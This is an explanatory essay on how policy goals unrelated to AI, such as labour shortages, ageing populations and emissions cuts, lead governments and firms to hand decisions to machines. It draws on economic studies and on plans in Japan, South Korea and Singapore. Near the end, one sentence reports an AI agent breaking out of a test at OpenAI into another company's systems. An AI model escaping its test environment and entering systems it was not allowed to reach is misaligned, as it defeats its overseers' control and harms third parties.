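# Policy goals unrelated to AI that push societies toward machine autonomy

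## What it means to hand control to machines, and which goals count as unrelated

When software recommends a temperature setting for a building's cooling plant, the technician who reads the recommendation still decides. If the owner then connects the software to the plant and lets it change the setting by itself, the decision passes from the technician to a machine, even though the software may be exactly the same. Governments and firms often hand over decisions like this for reasons that have nothing to do with artificial intelligence (AI). They cannot find enough workers, their populations are shrinking, they have promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions, or they fear another pandemic. Any of these pressures can push a society towards machine autonomy, in which machines operate with little or no human direction, even if nobody chose autonomy as an end in itself.

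### Delegation, mechanisation and fixed rules

Delegation means giving a machine the authority to make and carry out a decision that a person would otherwise make. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) treat it as more than dividing up a job, because whoever delegates also transfers authority and has to settle who is responsible for the outcome.

Much machinery involves no delegation of decisions. In mechanisation, a machine does the work and a person decides what it does. An excavator moves the earth, for example, but its driver chooses where to dig. The driver still makes that choice when steering by radio from outside the cab, so a machine with no one on board is not necessarily making its own decisions. The Defense Science Board (2016), a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, found that the vast majority of the department's robots and unmanned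 vehicles at the time worked by remote control.

A thermostat acts without human approval, and so does a protective relay, the device that disconnects a power line when the current passes a set level. But a person made the decision in advance by choosing the threshold, and anyone who knows the threshold can predict what the device will do. The Defense Science Board makes the same distinction. It considers a system merely automated if its rules permit no deviation. Autonomy, by its definition, results from "delegation of a decision to an authorized entity" that acts within set boundaries, and an autonomous system has to put together and select courses of action to achieve a goal.

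The boundary is less clear in practice. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues explain in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that most large cooling plants run on a "sequence of operations", a set of software rules that determine when equipment turns on and off and its target temperatures. These rules can become too numerous for any operator to keep in mind, but an engineer wrote them and can in principle trace an action back to the rule that caused it. With a controller that learns from data, engineers set an objective and some limits, and training determines what the controller chooses within those limits.

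### The four degrees of delegation

People can give a machine more or less control over a decision. Four degrees of control are enough for most purposes, and the quickest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the responsible person does nothing.

| Degree | The person's part | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Decides, with the machine's recommendation to hand | Nothing changes |
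| Approval | Must agree before the machine acts | The machine does not act |
| Supervision | Watches, and may intervene | The machine acts |
| Unsupervised action | None while the machine operates | The machine acts, and nobody is in a position to stop it |

The step from approval to supervision is probably the most important of them, though it looks small. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) covers both arrangements for an automated weapon. The operator can override the machine in both, and the only difference is that an attack needs the operator's active response under approval but goes ahead under supervision if the operator does nothing. An operator who is too distracted or overloaded to respond therefore in effect approves the attack under supervision.

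*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of this kind from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remotely operated undersea equipment, through the car industry's levels for automated driving, to recent scales for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps). *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also has four levels, ending with "human-out-of-the-loop". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) has five, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The "approver" level falls between approval and supervision in the table above, since the agent asks for consent only in situations that someone has marked as risky.

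Their essay's more useful claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent that can only operate a calculator has a great deal if it runs unsupervised in the background all day. Better technology therefore does not hand control to machines by itself. Somebody decides to do that, and one can ask for their reasons.

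Briefing slides from an earlier Defense Science Board study advised the department to "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy" and develop a reference framework instead. One reasonable objection to such scales is that they describe decisions better than whole machines, because a single machine may have different degrees of control over different decisions. A cooling controller, for example, might adjust a valve unsupervised but need approval to shut down a chiller.

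They also describe the formal arrangement, which may differ from what people do. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) borrows a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, the right to decide on paper, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. A system that draws up the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers still sign off on the decisions. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, build this into their definition of delegation, which covers any case where a person adopts an AI system's answer in a consequential decision with little checking. They concede that nobody yet knows how common this is. Their definition is too broad for sorting policies, because it depends on each user's habits, but it is a fair warning that a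 system that only advises on paper can in effect make the decisions when an office has too much to do.

### An example: cooling Google's data centres

Cooling in Google's data centres is a well-documented case of one system moving up the degrees of machine control. Servers give off heat, and the pumps, chillers and cooling towers that remove it use a lot of electricity. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, explained that the usual methods missed possible energy savings because the equipment interacts in ways that formulas and intuition often fail to capture, nobody can write a rule for every combination of weather and load, and each site has its own layout. Their team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained neural networks on past sensor readings to predict how efficiently a building would use energy. Other networks predicted temperature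 and pressure over the next hour to check that recommended actions would not breach the plant's operating limits. In a live test, the recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%.

At this stage the system gave advice, and operators vetted each recommendation and carried it out themselves. In August 2018 Google announced that the system was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a cycle that repeats every five minutes. The software takes readings from thousands of sensors, predicts how possible actions would affect energy use, discards those with low-confidence predictions, and picks the ones that should use the least energy within the safety limits. The local control system at the site then checks the chosen actions again and carries them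 out. Operators can leave AI control at any time, which returns the plant to its ordinary rules. In the table's terms, Google went from advice to supervision and skipped approval.

The software was installed to save energy and reduce carbon dioxide emissions, and its recommendations were already doing that. It was given direct control because the operators told the developers that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the system could achieve similar savings without the manual work. At least at first, the added benefit of direct control was less work for the staff.

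Direct control required extra caution, so Google confined the system to a narrower operating range than it might have used, which gave up some savings. The improvement over the historical baseline was 12% at launch and about 30% nine months later, and the company planned to widen the range as the technology matured. The 30% is an average under tighter limits and the earlier 40% is a maximum, so comparing them does not show that advice worked better. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) notes that Google's 2016 result is still the industry's best-known benchmark, and warns that reported savings are often not directly comparable.

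Later trials produced smaller savings. Luo and colleagues tested a related system at a university and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. At the two sites it used about 9% and 13% less energy than the existing rule-based controller. One of their methods was to alternate the two controllers daily so that both faced similar weather. They could cap the settings that the software chose, but they could not guarantee that the resulting temperatures and flows would stay in bounds, because that depended on the software's predictions being right. The building's fixed-rule safety checks stayed in place and could alter an action before it reached the equipment.

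### Which goals count as unrelated

An unrelated goal is a policy goal that would exist, and could be stated in full, even if AI did not exist. A target to cut national emissions by a given percentage by a given year is unrelated, because people can state it, debate it and measure progress towards it without mentioning AI. National leadership in AI does not count, since that goal could not exist without AI.

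Many plans contain both kinds of goal. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), for instance, includes population decline and labour shortages alongside the ambition to become "the most AI-friendly country in the world". For such plans, it makes sense to apply the test to each goal separately, then ask whether each measure would still be justified if the government dropped the AI ambition. Sometimes the answer will be unclear, because officials who want both things have no reason to work out which one justifies the measure.

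The test sorts goals but cannot show whether people hold them sincerely. Even a simple case like Google's cooling system can involve several motives. Its developers cited climate change. Joe Kava, then the company's vice president for data centres, mentioned both lower emissions and "millions of dollars" in energy savings, as VentureBeat reported in *Google puts AI in charge of data center cooling systems* (2018). Saving money passes the test because it would be an aim in a world without AI, although it is a business aim and not a public policy. Google also had AI to sell, and that commercial interest fails the test. By July 2022, the algorithms were still adjusting its data centres and the company had begun to offer a similar service to its cloud customers, according to The Star's *Can AI clean up one of the dirtiest corners of the corporate world?* (2022). These business motives do not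 make the emissions argument wrong, but they mean that cutting emissions was not the only reason for the system.

### Four routes from a goal to delegation

A goal that is not about machines, such as lower emissions, can still push a society toward machine autonomy, usually for one of four reasons. Machines may do work for which there are too few people, act faster than people can, keep people away from danger, or coordinate more devices than people could manage.

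The arguments from labour supply and population decline both rely mainly on a shortage of people, but they differ in time and scale. An employer with vacancies may fill them next year by paying more, while a country with fewer young adults has fewer workers overall. The climate argument relies on coordination and speed, because a power grid with wind and solar power and many batteries and car chargers has more to balance, and less time to do it, than one with a few big power stations. The pandemic argument relies on danger, since ordinary contact between people becomes hazardous, and on speed, since an outbreak grows while officials deliberate. Pandemics can also create a shortage of people when staff fall ill.

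Military planners made a similar list for quite different purposes. The Defense Science Board included rapid decisions, complex coordination, dangerous missions, long endurance, large volumes of varied data and unreliable communications among the problems that autonomy could ease. Endurance is closely related to staff shortages, because a machine needs no relief at the end of a shift. Poor communications are a separate reason for delegation, because a vehicle that loses contact with its operator must either operate on its own or stop.

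Some of these reasons for using machines require more autonomy than others. Danger alone requires only that people keep their distance, and they can still make the decisions by remote control. A need for speed can rule out human approval, but a fixed rule may be fast enough, as the protective relay shows. Coordination makes it impractical for people to approve every action, but they can still set the limits. A shortage of workers is harder to address without autonomy, because remote operators must also be hired. Remote control eases the shortage only if one operator can look after several machines, and Tomašev and colleagues point out that the number a person can oversee without fatigue or too many errors varies with the task.

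### The argument from urgency

The same argument recurs, with different goals, in labour policy, climate policy and public health: the goal is urgent, people cannot meet it or cannot meet it in time, machines can, and therefore machines should be given control. The argument is persuasive partly because its first premise is often true and widely accepted, and because anyone who doubts the conclusion can seem to doubt the goal.

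The argument is weakest at its third step, "machines can," which usually means that machines can help, while the conclusion is that they should decide. Machines can help at any of the four degrees of delegation, including advice, so the argument needs a reason why a lower degree would not do. Google had such a reason, because the operators had complained about manual work. The argument also needs assurance, meaning evidence from testing and monitoring that the system is safe enough for the stated use. Urgency does not provide that evidence, though it can tempt people to go without it. A goal outruns safety when people hand over control before they have the assurance they would have required under less pressure.

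When asked about delegation, people tend to distinguish between getting help from a machine and handing it the whole task. In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) asked Americans recruited online how much of 100 tasks they would give to AI. Respondents most often preferred that a person lead and a machine assist, and no task had an average preference for full automation. This is weak evidence about any particular job, because each version of the survey had only about five answers per task and the respondents had never used today's systems.

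Data-centre operators are better placed to judge, and they make the same distinction. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, found that 71% would trust a suitably trained AI system to analyse sensor data or rank alarms. Only 31%, down from 35% a year earlier, would let it choose equipment settings within preset ranges, which is roughly the power that Google handed over in 2018. Just 16% would let it change the configuration of mechanical and electrical equipment. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues attribute this reluctance largely to reports of AI errors elsewhere, so it does not prove that the systems are unsafe. They expect it to change as operators gain experience with specialist tools. Operators are reluctant even though more than half of the respondents reported difficulty finding qualified candidates for open jobs.

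## Labour scarcity: why employers short of workers automate

Like data-centre operators, employers in many industries struggle to hire, and they give this as a reason for buying machines. The argument is that a shortage of workers makes labour expensive, so employers install machines that can do the work for less. Economists have good evidence that this happens with factory robots and farm machinery. They know much less about whether the same pressure leads employers to let machines make decisions.

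### What economists mean by a shortage

A labour shortage exists when employers offer more jobs than there are workers willing to take them at the current wage. Suppose the farms in a district offer 100 jobs at $15 an hour and only 80 people want them. The district is 20 workers short. If pay rises to $17, some people will move from other kinds of work and some farmers will decide that another worker is not worth the money, so there might be 90 jobs and 90 people to fill them. The shortage is then over, although the farmers who stopped hiring may still say that they cannot find staff. Employers who say this often mean that they cannot find staff at the wage they are offering. American trucking firms and their critics have long disagreed about whether drivers are unavailable or just unavailable at current pay.

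The political use of "labour scarcity" is looser. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has described its members as moving from a shortage of jobs to a shortage of workers as their populations age. This description is based on the number of working-age people and does not take wages into account.

Employers can have sound reasons for not raising pay. A public hospital may have to follow a national pay scale, and higher wages for electricians take several years to produce more trained electricians. Raising pay for recruits also tends to mean raising it for everyone. A firm with eight workers at $15 an hour might need ten, and have to pay $17 to attract the last two. The two recruits cost $34 an hour, and matching their pay costs another $16 for the existing eight, so each recruit adds $25 an hour to the firm's wage bill. A machine that does one person's work for $20 an hour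 is cheaper, even though it costs more than the wage. Employers can therefore be sincere when they complain about hiring, and may automate, even where a pay rise would fill every post.

### When a firm replaces a worker with a machine

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) model how labour scarcity leads to automation in *Demographics and Automation*. In their model, middle-aged workers, a group that includes younger ones, do manual production work, while older workers do support and service tasks. This is a simplification, but it roughly fits US census data, in which the ratio of blue-collar workers to white-collar and service workers drops sharply from about age 50 or 55.

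As a population ages, production workers become scarcer relative to older workers, and production wages rise. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this a shortage, but in their model wages adjust until labour supply equals demand, so no employer has an unfilled vacancy and scarcity affects firms only through wages.

For each task that a machine is technically able to do, the firm compares two costs. One is the wage divided by the worker's productivity, which gives the cost of getting a unit of work from a person. The other is the price of getting the same unit from a machine. The firm automates if the person costs more. Acemoglu and Restrepo's formula for the proportional saving is:

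π = [1 / (1 − ζ)] × [1 − (A × P / W)^(1 − ζ)]

Here W is the wage, A is the worker's productivity relative to the machine, P is the machine's rental price, and ζ (zeta) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily a firm can make up for less of one task with more of another. If W/A is greater than P, π is positive and the firm automates. As ζ approaches 1, the formula simplifies to the natural logarithm of W / (A × P).

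With invented numbers, and ζ close to 1, the rule works like this:

| Wage | Worker's productivity | Machine price | Cost of a unit from a worker | Does the firm automate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | 25 | 24 | No |
| 30 | 1 | 25 | 30 | Yes, saving about 18% |
| 30 | 1.25 | 25 | 24 | No |
| 24 | 1 | 20 | 24 | Yes, saving about 18% |

The same machine is available in the first two rows, but the firm uses it only when labour becomes more expensive. (A simple percentage calculation puts the saving from 30 to 25 at about 17%, as does the formula when ζ is zero, so the elasticity makes little difference here.) The third row shows that more productive workers can keep their jobs at the higher wage. In the last row the wage is unchanged, and a cheaper machine has the same effect as a more expensive worker. A firm may therefore automate because it received a subsidy or the technology improved,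 even if it isn't short of workers.

The model also covers the companies that develop the machines. Higher wages for production workers make automation technology more valuable to its buyers, so suppliers invest more in inventing it. Once it exists, they can sell it anywhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite an estimate that manufacturers installed 381,000 robots worldwide in 2017, and that more than 80% of them came from Germany and Japan. Scarcity in an ageing country can therefore lead to automation in a country with plenty of workers. In the model, automation that a country develops because of its own ageing never lowers wages there overall, but wages and employment may both fall in a country that adopts it because world technology has advanced.

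### What happened in countries that aged quickly

To test the theory, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared the growth in industrial robots across 60 countries between 1993 and 2014. They measured ageing as the change in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to people aged 21 to 55 between 1990 and 2025, using the United Nations forecast for 2025. They included expected ageing because a robot lasts about 12 years, so a firm buying one in the 2010s had reason to think about the workforce of the 2020s.

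On average, the number of robots per thousand industrial workers rose from 0.63 to 3.47. It rose from 0.87 to 5.05 in the faster-ageing half of the countries and from 0.40 to 1.90 in the other half. Ageing alone accounted for about 35% of the variation between countries. A 10-percentage-point rise in the ageing ratio was associated with about 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, a large difference compared with the average increase of about three.

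The correlation could run the other way, because young workers may emigrate if robots take factory jobs, leaving an older population behind. To address this, Acemoglu and Restrepo used birth rates from 1950 to 1984 to predict how much each country would age, then related robots only to the predicted ageing. The robots of the 1990s and any later migration could not have affected those earlier births. This method gave slightly larger estimates than the simple correlation did. It assumes that birth rates affected robots only through the age of the population. The most likely other routes are schooling and women's employment, and controlling for changes in both made the estimates smaller but did not remove the effect.

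Several other findings support the explanation. Ageing between 1950 and 1990 did not predict later robot adoption, as expected if firms respond to present and future scarcity. The link between ageing and robot adoption also held within industries, and was stronger in those that relied more on middle-aged workers. Ten points of additional ageing raised yearly installations by 0.25 robots per thousand workers in chemicals, plastics and pharmaceuticals, but by only 0.05 in textiles. Within the United States, areas that aged faster were more likely to have firms that install and maintain robots. Manufacturing wages rose relative to other wages where populations aged, which connects ageing to firms' decisions to automate.

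Acemoglu and Restrepo found no consistent sign that robot adoption rises with women's share of the workforce, which they called a puzzle. Women are less likely than men to do blue-collar work, so a rise in their share should also make production workers scarcer and lead employers to adopt more robots. More schooling, which also draws people away from factory work, was associated with more robots in OECD countries.

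The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. *Automation Can Be a Response to an Aging Workforce* (2018), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of an earlier draft, reported that ageing accounted for almost 40% of the variation between countries, but that the same 10-point rise was associated with only 0.9 more robots per thousand workers. In that draft, ageing explained a quarter of the gap in robot use between Germany and the United States. The published article attributes half of the gap to ageing in its main estimate, and about 80% when countries with more manufacturing are given more weight. Japan, the country people mention most often when discussing ageing and automation, is not among the 60 countries in the comparison of robot stocks. Acemoglu and Restrepo left it out because the official count of Japanese robots changed its definition in 2000, though it does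 appear in their data on robot exports and patents.

They also found that the age mix of the population mattered for robot adoption. Once they had accounted for ageing, countries with shrinking or slow-growing populations did not adopt more robots than others. A government therefore cannot assume from this research that firms will automate just because its population is shrinking.

### No effect on computers

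Ageing countries bought more of other automated machines as well as robots. Using trade records for 129 countries, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that countries that aged faster imported more numerically controlled machine tools, automatic welding machines and automatic looms, relative to other equipment. These countries did not import more manual machine tools, machines without numerical control, or computers. Ageing countries also had more robotics patents, but no increase in computer patents.

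These results suggest that ageing increased demand specifically for machines that replace production workers. If ageing countries had simply been investing more in everything, they would also have imported more manual tools and computers. Imports of washing machines and vending machines did not rise either, as they should have if older consumers had wanted more automated products and services.

The result for computers is harder to apply to AI. It might mean that a scarcity of workers does little to encourage technology that handles information. But Acemoglu and Restrepo point out that computers often help people with existing tasks and automate only a smaller set, so a scarcity of workers gives firms no clear reason to buy more of them. In this respect, software that does an entire job by itself would be more like a robot than a 1995 office computer.

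### Farms that lost their workers at once

The end of the bracero programme, under which Mexicans worked temporarily on American farms, cut the supply of labour suddenly, whereas ageing does so slowly and alongside many other changes. The US government excluded almost half a million workers when it ended the programme at the close of 1964. It aimed to improve conditions for American farm workers, on the reasoning that scarcer labour should raise wages.

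Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, treated this as a natural experiment, meaning an event outside the researchers' control that affects some places more than others. They used data on the farm labour market to compare states by how exposed they were to the loss of braceros. If the policy had worked as intended, wages or employment should have improved most in the states that lost the most workers, but they could not detect any effect. In the 2017 working-paper version, they attribute this mainly to farmers adopting technology that needed less labour and changing the crops they grew. Acemoglu and Restrepo, who cite the study in support of their theory, mention mechanical harvesters and crops that were easier to mechanise.

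The earlier example suggests how this result can fit the model, in which higher wages make firms automate. If a harvester costs the equivalent of 25 and the wage is 24, losing workers pushes the wage up only as far as 25, because beyond that point farmers prefer the machine. A large loss of workers can therefore produce a lot of mechanisation and a rise in pay too small to show up in the statistics. Failing to detect a rise does not prove there was none, and some farm workers may have gained. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that restricting immigration raises pay in jobs that a machine can already do.

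It also shows that automation is only one way employers adjust. Some farmers switched to crops that did not require the missing workers. Offices can similarly offer fewer services or drop paperwork that nobody needs. An employer who presents machines and unfilled vacancies as the only choices leaves out these options.

Two other studies that Acemoglu and Restrepo cite also link labour scarcity to the adoption of machines. Ethan Lewis found that metal and equipment plants adopted more automation in US cities that received fewer low-skilled immigrants in the 1980s. Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri used a model of American farming before 1940 to argue that stagnant wages had slowed the spread of the tractor. Together with the bracero study, they make it unlikely that the link is limited to robots or to ageing.

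### Whose work AI can do

Labour scarcity leads to automation only where machines can do the scarce workers' jobs. Industrial robots suited ageing countries well because they replaced middle-aged production workers, whom those countries were running short of. AI may suit these countries less well. *Old workers, young machines* (Rees 2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, finds that AI and robots substitute most readily for workers in industries with young workforces, such as finance. Industries with large, older workforces, such as farming and health care, offer less scope for substitution.

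The bracero farms were different because farmers in the 1960s could switch to crops that machines could harvest. The work that people still do on farms today is probably the hardest to mechanise. Acemoglu and Restrepo's data are consistent with Rees, since farming comes near the bottom of their index of the share of working hours that industrial robots could replace. In health care, the gap between the need for workers and what machines can do helps to explain why governments have paid for research on care robots.

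André and Schief (2026), in *A potential boost from AI in ageing societies*, studied individual workers instead of industries. They used the OECD's international survey of adult skills to estimate each age group's exposure to AI, meaning how far AI could affect its work, either by doing tasks for workers (automation) or by helping workers do them (augmentation). Total exposure was highest in the middle of working life, although the differences between age groups shrank when they compared people with similar education and occupations in the same country. Exposure to automation alone was higher among the young and fell quickly with age. André and Schief think this is because experience tends to complement AI.

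The two papers agree that AI substitutes more for young workers than for older ones, but their findings have different implications for labour shortages. On Rees's figures, retirements will leave many vacancies in industries where machines can do little to fill them. André and Schief's findings give more reason for optimism, because a technology that helps experienced people get more done can ease a shortage without replacing anybody. AI may even suit an ageing society, which is short of young workers above all, because it is best at the tasks they do.

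Which reading is right depends largely on whether people move between industries. Software that replaces junior staff at a bank does nothing for a hospital short of nurses unless some people who would have worked at the bank train as nurses. Pizzinelli and Tavares (2025), in *AI and the Future of Work in an Aging Economy*, found that in the United States between 2010 and 2019 older workers changed employers, industries and occupations less often than younger ones. Unemployed young graduates took just under three months on average to find a job, and older graduates took about two months longer. If AI mainly displaces the young, the workers it displaces are those most able to move. André and Schief are more cautious about ageing societies as a whole, where they think retraining, the movement of workers and business creation may all be weaker.

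However, exposure is only an estimate of what AI could do. It does not show whether employers short of workers adopt AI sooner than others, and the findings for robots may not hold for AI. Acemoglu and Restrepo wrote in 2021 that there was little research on automation outside production work, where most uses of AI lie. The SEACEN Centre (2026), a research and training body for Asian central banks, reports that many Asian economies are promoting technology in response to labour shortages, but describes the results as complex. A convincing test for AI would need a source of labour scarcity unrelated to AI, just as birth rates in the 1950s were unrelated to robots.

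### From replacing workers to replacing decisions

In the best of this evidence, people still made most of the decisions. A typical factory robot between 1993 and 2014 repeated movements that an engineer had programmed, and a farm worker drove the harvester. A count of robots per thousand workers includes both robots that follow a fixed programme and robots that choose their own actions, so even a perfect estimate of how ageing affects the number of robots would not show how it affects the delegation of decisions to machines.

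The table's numbers illustrate one reason to expect some effect. Suppose a machine costs 25 and does the work of one person, but needs a supervisor who earns the same wage as the worker. At a wage of 30, a machine with its own supervisor costs 55, and no firm would buy it. If one person can supervise seven machines, supervision adds about 4.3 to the cost of each, and the machine becomes slightly cheaper than the worker. An employer who wants to automate at that wage therefore needs machines that require little attention.

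If scarcity pushes the wage up to 40, machines become worth using even with one supervisor for every three. Greater scarcity can thus make closely supervised machines affordable, so employers who say that a lack of workers forces them to remove supervision may be wrong. But a higher wage also increases the saving from reducing supervision. Going from five machines per supervisor to ten saves 3 per machine at the lower wage and 4 at the higher one.

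To find out which of these matters more in practice, researchers would have to record who makes each decision before and after a machine arrives, and how many machines each person oversees. Robot counts, trade records and patents don't contain either kind of information.

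## Population decline as a government's reason for autonomous systems

A government has a different reason for wanting machines than an employer does. The employer compares what a worker and a machine would cost over the next few years. The government fears that it will be unable to staff some services, some regions or the army at all. A bus company that cannot find drivers for a route can raise pay, buy a self-driving bus or drop the route, but if it drops the route, the local government still has residents who need to reach a hospital. Governments can also see the shortage coming decades ahead, because everyone who will be 20 in 2045, apart from future immigrants, is already alive.

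Japan, South Korea and Singapore have all made plans to use machines in response.

### Japan's plan: from tools to decisions

Japan's population fell in 2024 for the fourteenth year in a row, Fortune (2026) reported, and its working-age population is projected to shrink by nearly 15 million over two decades. In its second AI Basic Plan, dated July 2026, the Government of Japan lists population decline first among the "longstanding challenges" that AI can help to resolve, followed by insufficient domestic investment and stagnant wages. Local governments must maintain services while their populations shrink and their infrastructure becomes more expensive to maintain, so the national government wants them to move procedures fully online and automate their operations. It also promises subsidies and practical help to firms in rural areas, where it considers labour shortages most evident.

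This plan came only seven months after the first. The government writes that in that time AI has been changing from a tool that helps people draft documents into "an entity capable of undertaking decision-making and execution for organizations and society", by which it means AI agents. It wants all organisations to review how they make decisions "on the premise of AI".

In describing this change, the government points to better technology and faster adoption abroad, and treats the use of agents as a matter of economic, military and technological strength. Population decline does not explain the change. The government mentions labour shortages afterwards, as the reason Japan in particular should expect large benefits. A town hall with too few clerks has a reason to want software that processes applications, but the shortage does not determine whether the software should also grant or refuse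 them.

The government's stated aim is for people to solve problems with AI while keeping responsibility for decisions. It has not settled what that requires. A footnote lists three arrangements that are still under discussion:

- "Human in the loop" means that people take a direct part in the AI's work, which could be advice or approval in the terms used earlier.
- "Human on the loop" means that people design and monitor the process while the AI carries out the tasks, which is supervision.
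- "Human in the lead" means that people control AI as a tool and keep the initiative in making decisions.

The last of these is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI is becoming more than a tool. It also leaves open whether anyone has to agree before the AI acts.

Officials warn that agents may blur who is responsible for what. They have asked ministries to write rules for agents in public administration and to keep examining who should answer for any damage. The government has opened its own generative AI system to 180,000 employees and intends to add agents to it. Letting an agent handle a benefit claim from start to finish would delegate far more than using the system to draft a memo, and the rules for that do not exist yet.

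### Ten million robots by 2040

The Japanese Cabinet Secretariat's *ＡＩロボティクス戦略* (AI Robotics Strategy, 2026) sets a goal of about 10 million AI robots at work in the country by 2040, across 18 fields that include care, farming, policing and defence. Officials added the figure in a May 2026 revision. The goals in the Secretariat's March summary, *AIロボティクス戦略*, mention a labour shortage and early adoption but give no number of robots.

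The strategy mainly covers multi-purpose robots, which perceive their surroundings, judge what to do and act. Its target is therefore more directly relevant to delegation than the robot counts in the research on ageing. Other policies cover self-driving cars and drones.

The Japanese Cabinet Secretariat's *各分野別のＡＩロボティクス実装ロードマップ* (2026), a set of plans for each field, sets targets of 160,000 robots in small-batch manufacturing by 2030 and 2.21 million by 2040, and of 80,000 and 1.6 million for warehouses and deliveries. Most of the growth would come after 2030. According to a note, the estimates assume that the government can make full use of the policy resources it needs, so they are closer to ambitions than to forecasts. The totals also don't show how much of the expected loss of workers the robots would make up for, because one robot might do the work of several people or a small part of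 one person's job.

The same officials acknowledge that AI-controlled robots can so far do only simple tasks and have problems with speed and precision, and that mobile robots need laborious preparation and intermittent help from staff. Until about 2030, the government will therefore concentrate on robots that patrol or move things, and leave work that needs dexterous fingers until later. The Star's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026) likewise noted that the performance of AI robots in real settings remains limited despite heavy investment.

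Japan's earlier robot strategies, from 2015 and 2019, produced trials and some early successes, but its Cabinet Secretariat concedes that adoption did not spread as widely as hoped. Manufacturers would not invest in mass production without customers, who were unwilling to pay the high prices that came with small production runs. In response, the government will support supply and demand together, instead of developing and demonstrating the technology first and encouraging adoption afterwards. Public bodies responsible for disaster response, construction and defence will act as dependable buyers. The government also intends to tie its support to safety certification, but has not yet set up the certification scheme.

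The project is well funded, but much of the money is for models and chips. *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project* (2026) reported that the industry ministry, METI, would give 387.3 billion yen to develop a Japanese model for controlling robots. According to the market-research firm IDC (2026), this is the first year's share of a one-trillion-yen commitment, which SiliconANGLE (2026) put at about $6.28 billion over five years. In a statement published by METI, the prime minister anticipates 80 trillion yen of public and private investment in "physical AI", including semiconductors, by fiscal 2040. The AI Basic Plan contains a similar projection, which appears to assign 68 trillion yen to semiconductors and only 10.5 trillion to physical AI such as robots.

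Labour shortages cannot justify all of this spending. The robotics strategy's first goal is to win more than 30% of a world market that officials expect to reach 60 trillion yen. They see population decline as a commercial opportunity as well as a problem, reasoning that ageing countries will want these robots before others do and that robots working in Japan will produce the data Japanese manufacturers need to improve them. Winning a share of the AI robot market is a goal related to AI. Without that goal, the government might still want robots in nursing homes, but imported ones could do the job just as well, and it would have to justify funding a Japanese model on grounds of national security.

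### South Korea and Singapore

*From Labor Scarcity to AI Society* (Draudt-Véjares and Zhuang, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, compares how five East Asian governments are preparing for AI at work. It finds that they mostly treat AI as a way to make better use of scarce workers, while the American debate focuses on job losses. Japan gives firms incentives and lets them lead. South Korea relies more on industrial policy, with training centres, retraining programmes and guidelines on how AI will affect each occupation. Singapore redesigns jobs task by task and pays for workers to learn new ones.

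South Korea uses more industrial robots relative to its workforce than any other country. The Korea Times (2026) reported 1,012 for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, compared with 419 in Japan and a world average of 162. It also cited a forecast, from a report on low fertility in Asia, that shrinking labour pools will intensify automation. But the report also attributes automation to the region's electronics and machinery industries, which make robots quicker and cheaper to install. A country with those industries would probably have many robots even if its population were growing.

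*Governing Aging Economies* (Draudt-Véjares, 2026) treats South Korea's population decline as a problem for the whole government, affecting work, public finances and welfare as well as care. Under the national plan for 2026, the labour ministry is preparing for a shortage of workers while also drawing up compensation for people who lose their jobs to AI. These aims can be compatible, since a country may have too many office staff and too few carers, but they make it harder to argue that every job is automated because of a shortage.

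In Singapore, Prime Minister Wong argued in his annual policy speech in August 2026, *National Day Rally 2026* (Wong, 2026), that self-driving vehicles could ease a shortage of drivers. He said that bus drivers were becoming harder to recruit and that two-thirds of taxi drivers were already 60 or over. He promised to expand the service only once the technology was proven, and no faster than the government could retrain drivers and help them into other jobs. AsiaOne's *NDR 2026* (2026) reported that more than 11,500 people had tried the fixed-route shuttles in the district of Punggol, and that six driverless buses had arrived for testing.

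Singapore's measures show that the size of a driver shortage can change. Sun Xueling, senior minister of state for transport, announced retraining with up to 90% salary support for drivers who change jobs. One option is driving buses, which she linked to recent announcements on higher pay. The government is thus helping some taxi drivers, who may soon be less in demand, move to buses, which need more drivers now but may also become driverless.

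All three governments promise to keep people in charge, but at different points. Japan wants people to retain responsibility for decisions and is still discussing how. South Korea has gone further with its AI Framework Act, which has been in force since January 2026 and requires operators of "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care and energy, to arrange for people to manage and supervise it. Wong promised that "people remain in control" of AI in general, shortly after describing an AI agent that had broken out of a test at OpenAI and into another company's systems. Nobody can approve each turn of the wheel in a self-driving bus, but people can decide where and when it runs and may be able to supervise it from a distance.

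### The argument and its four premises

The case for replacing missing workers with machines depends on four claims: that the workforce will shrink; that immigration, later retirement and higher pay cannot fill the gap; that the services those workers would have provided must continue; and that machines can provide them.

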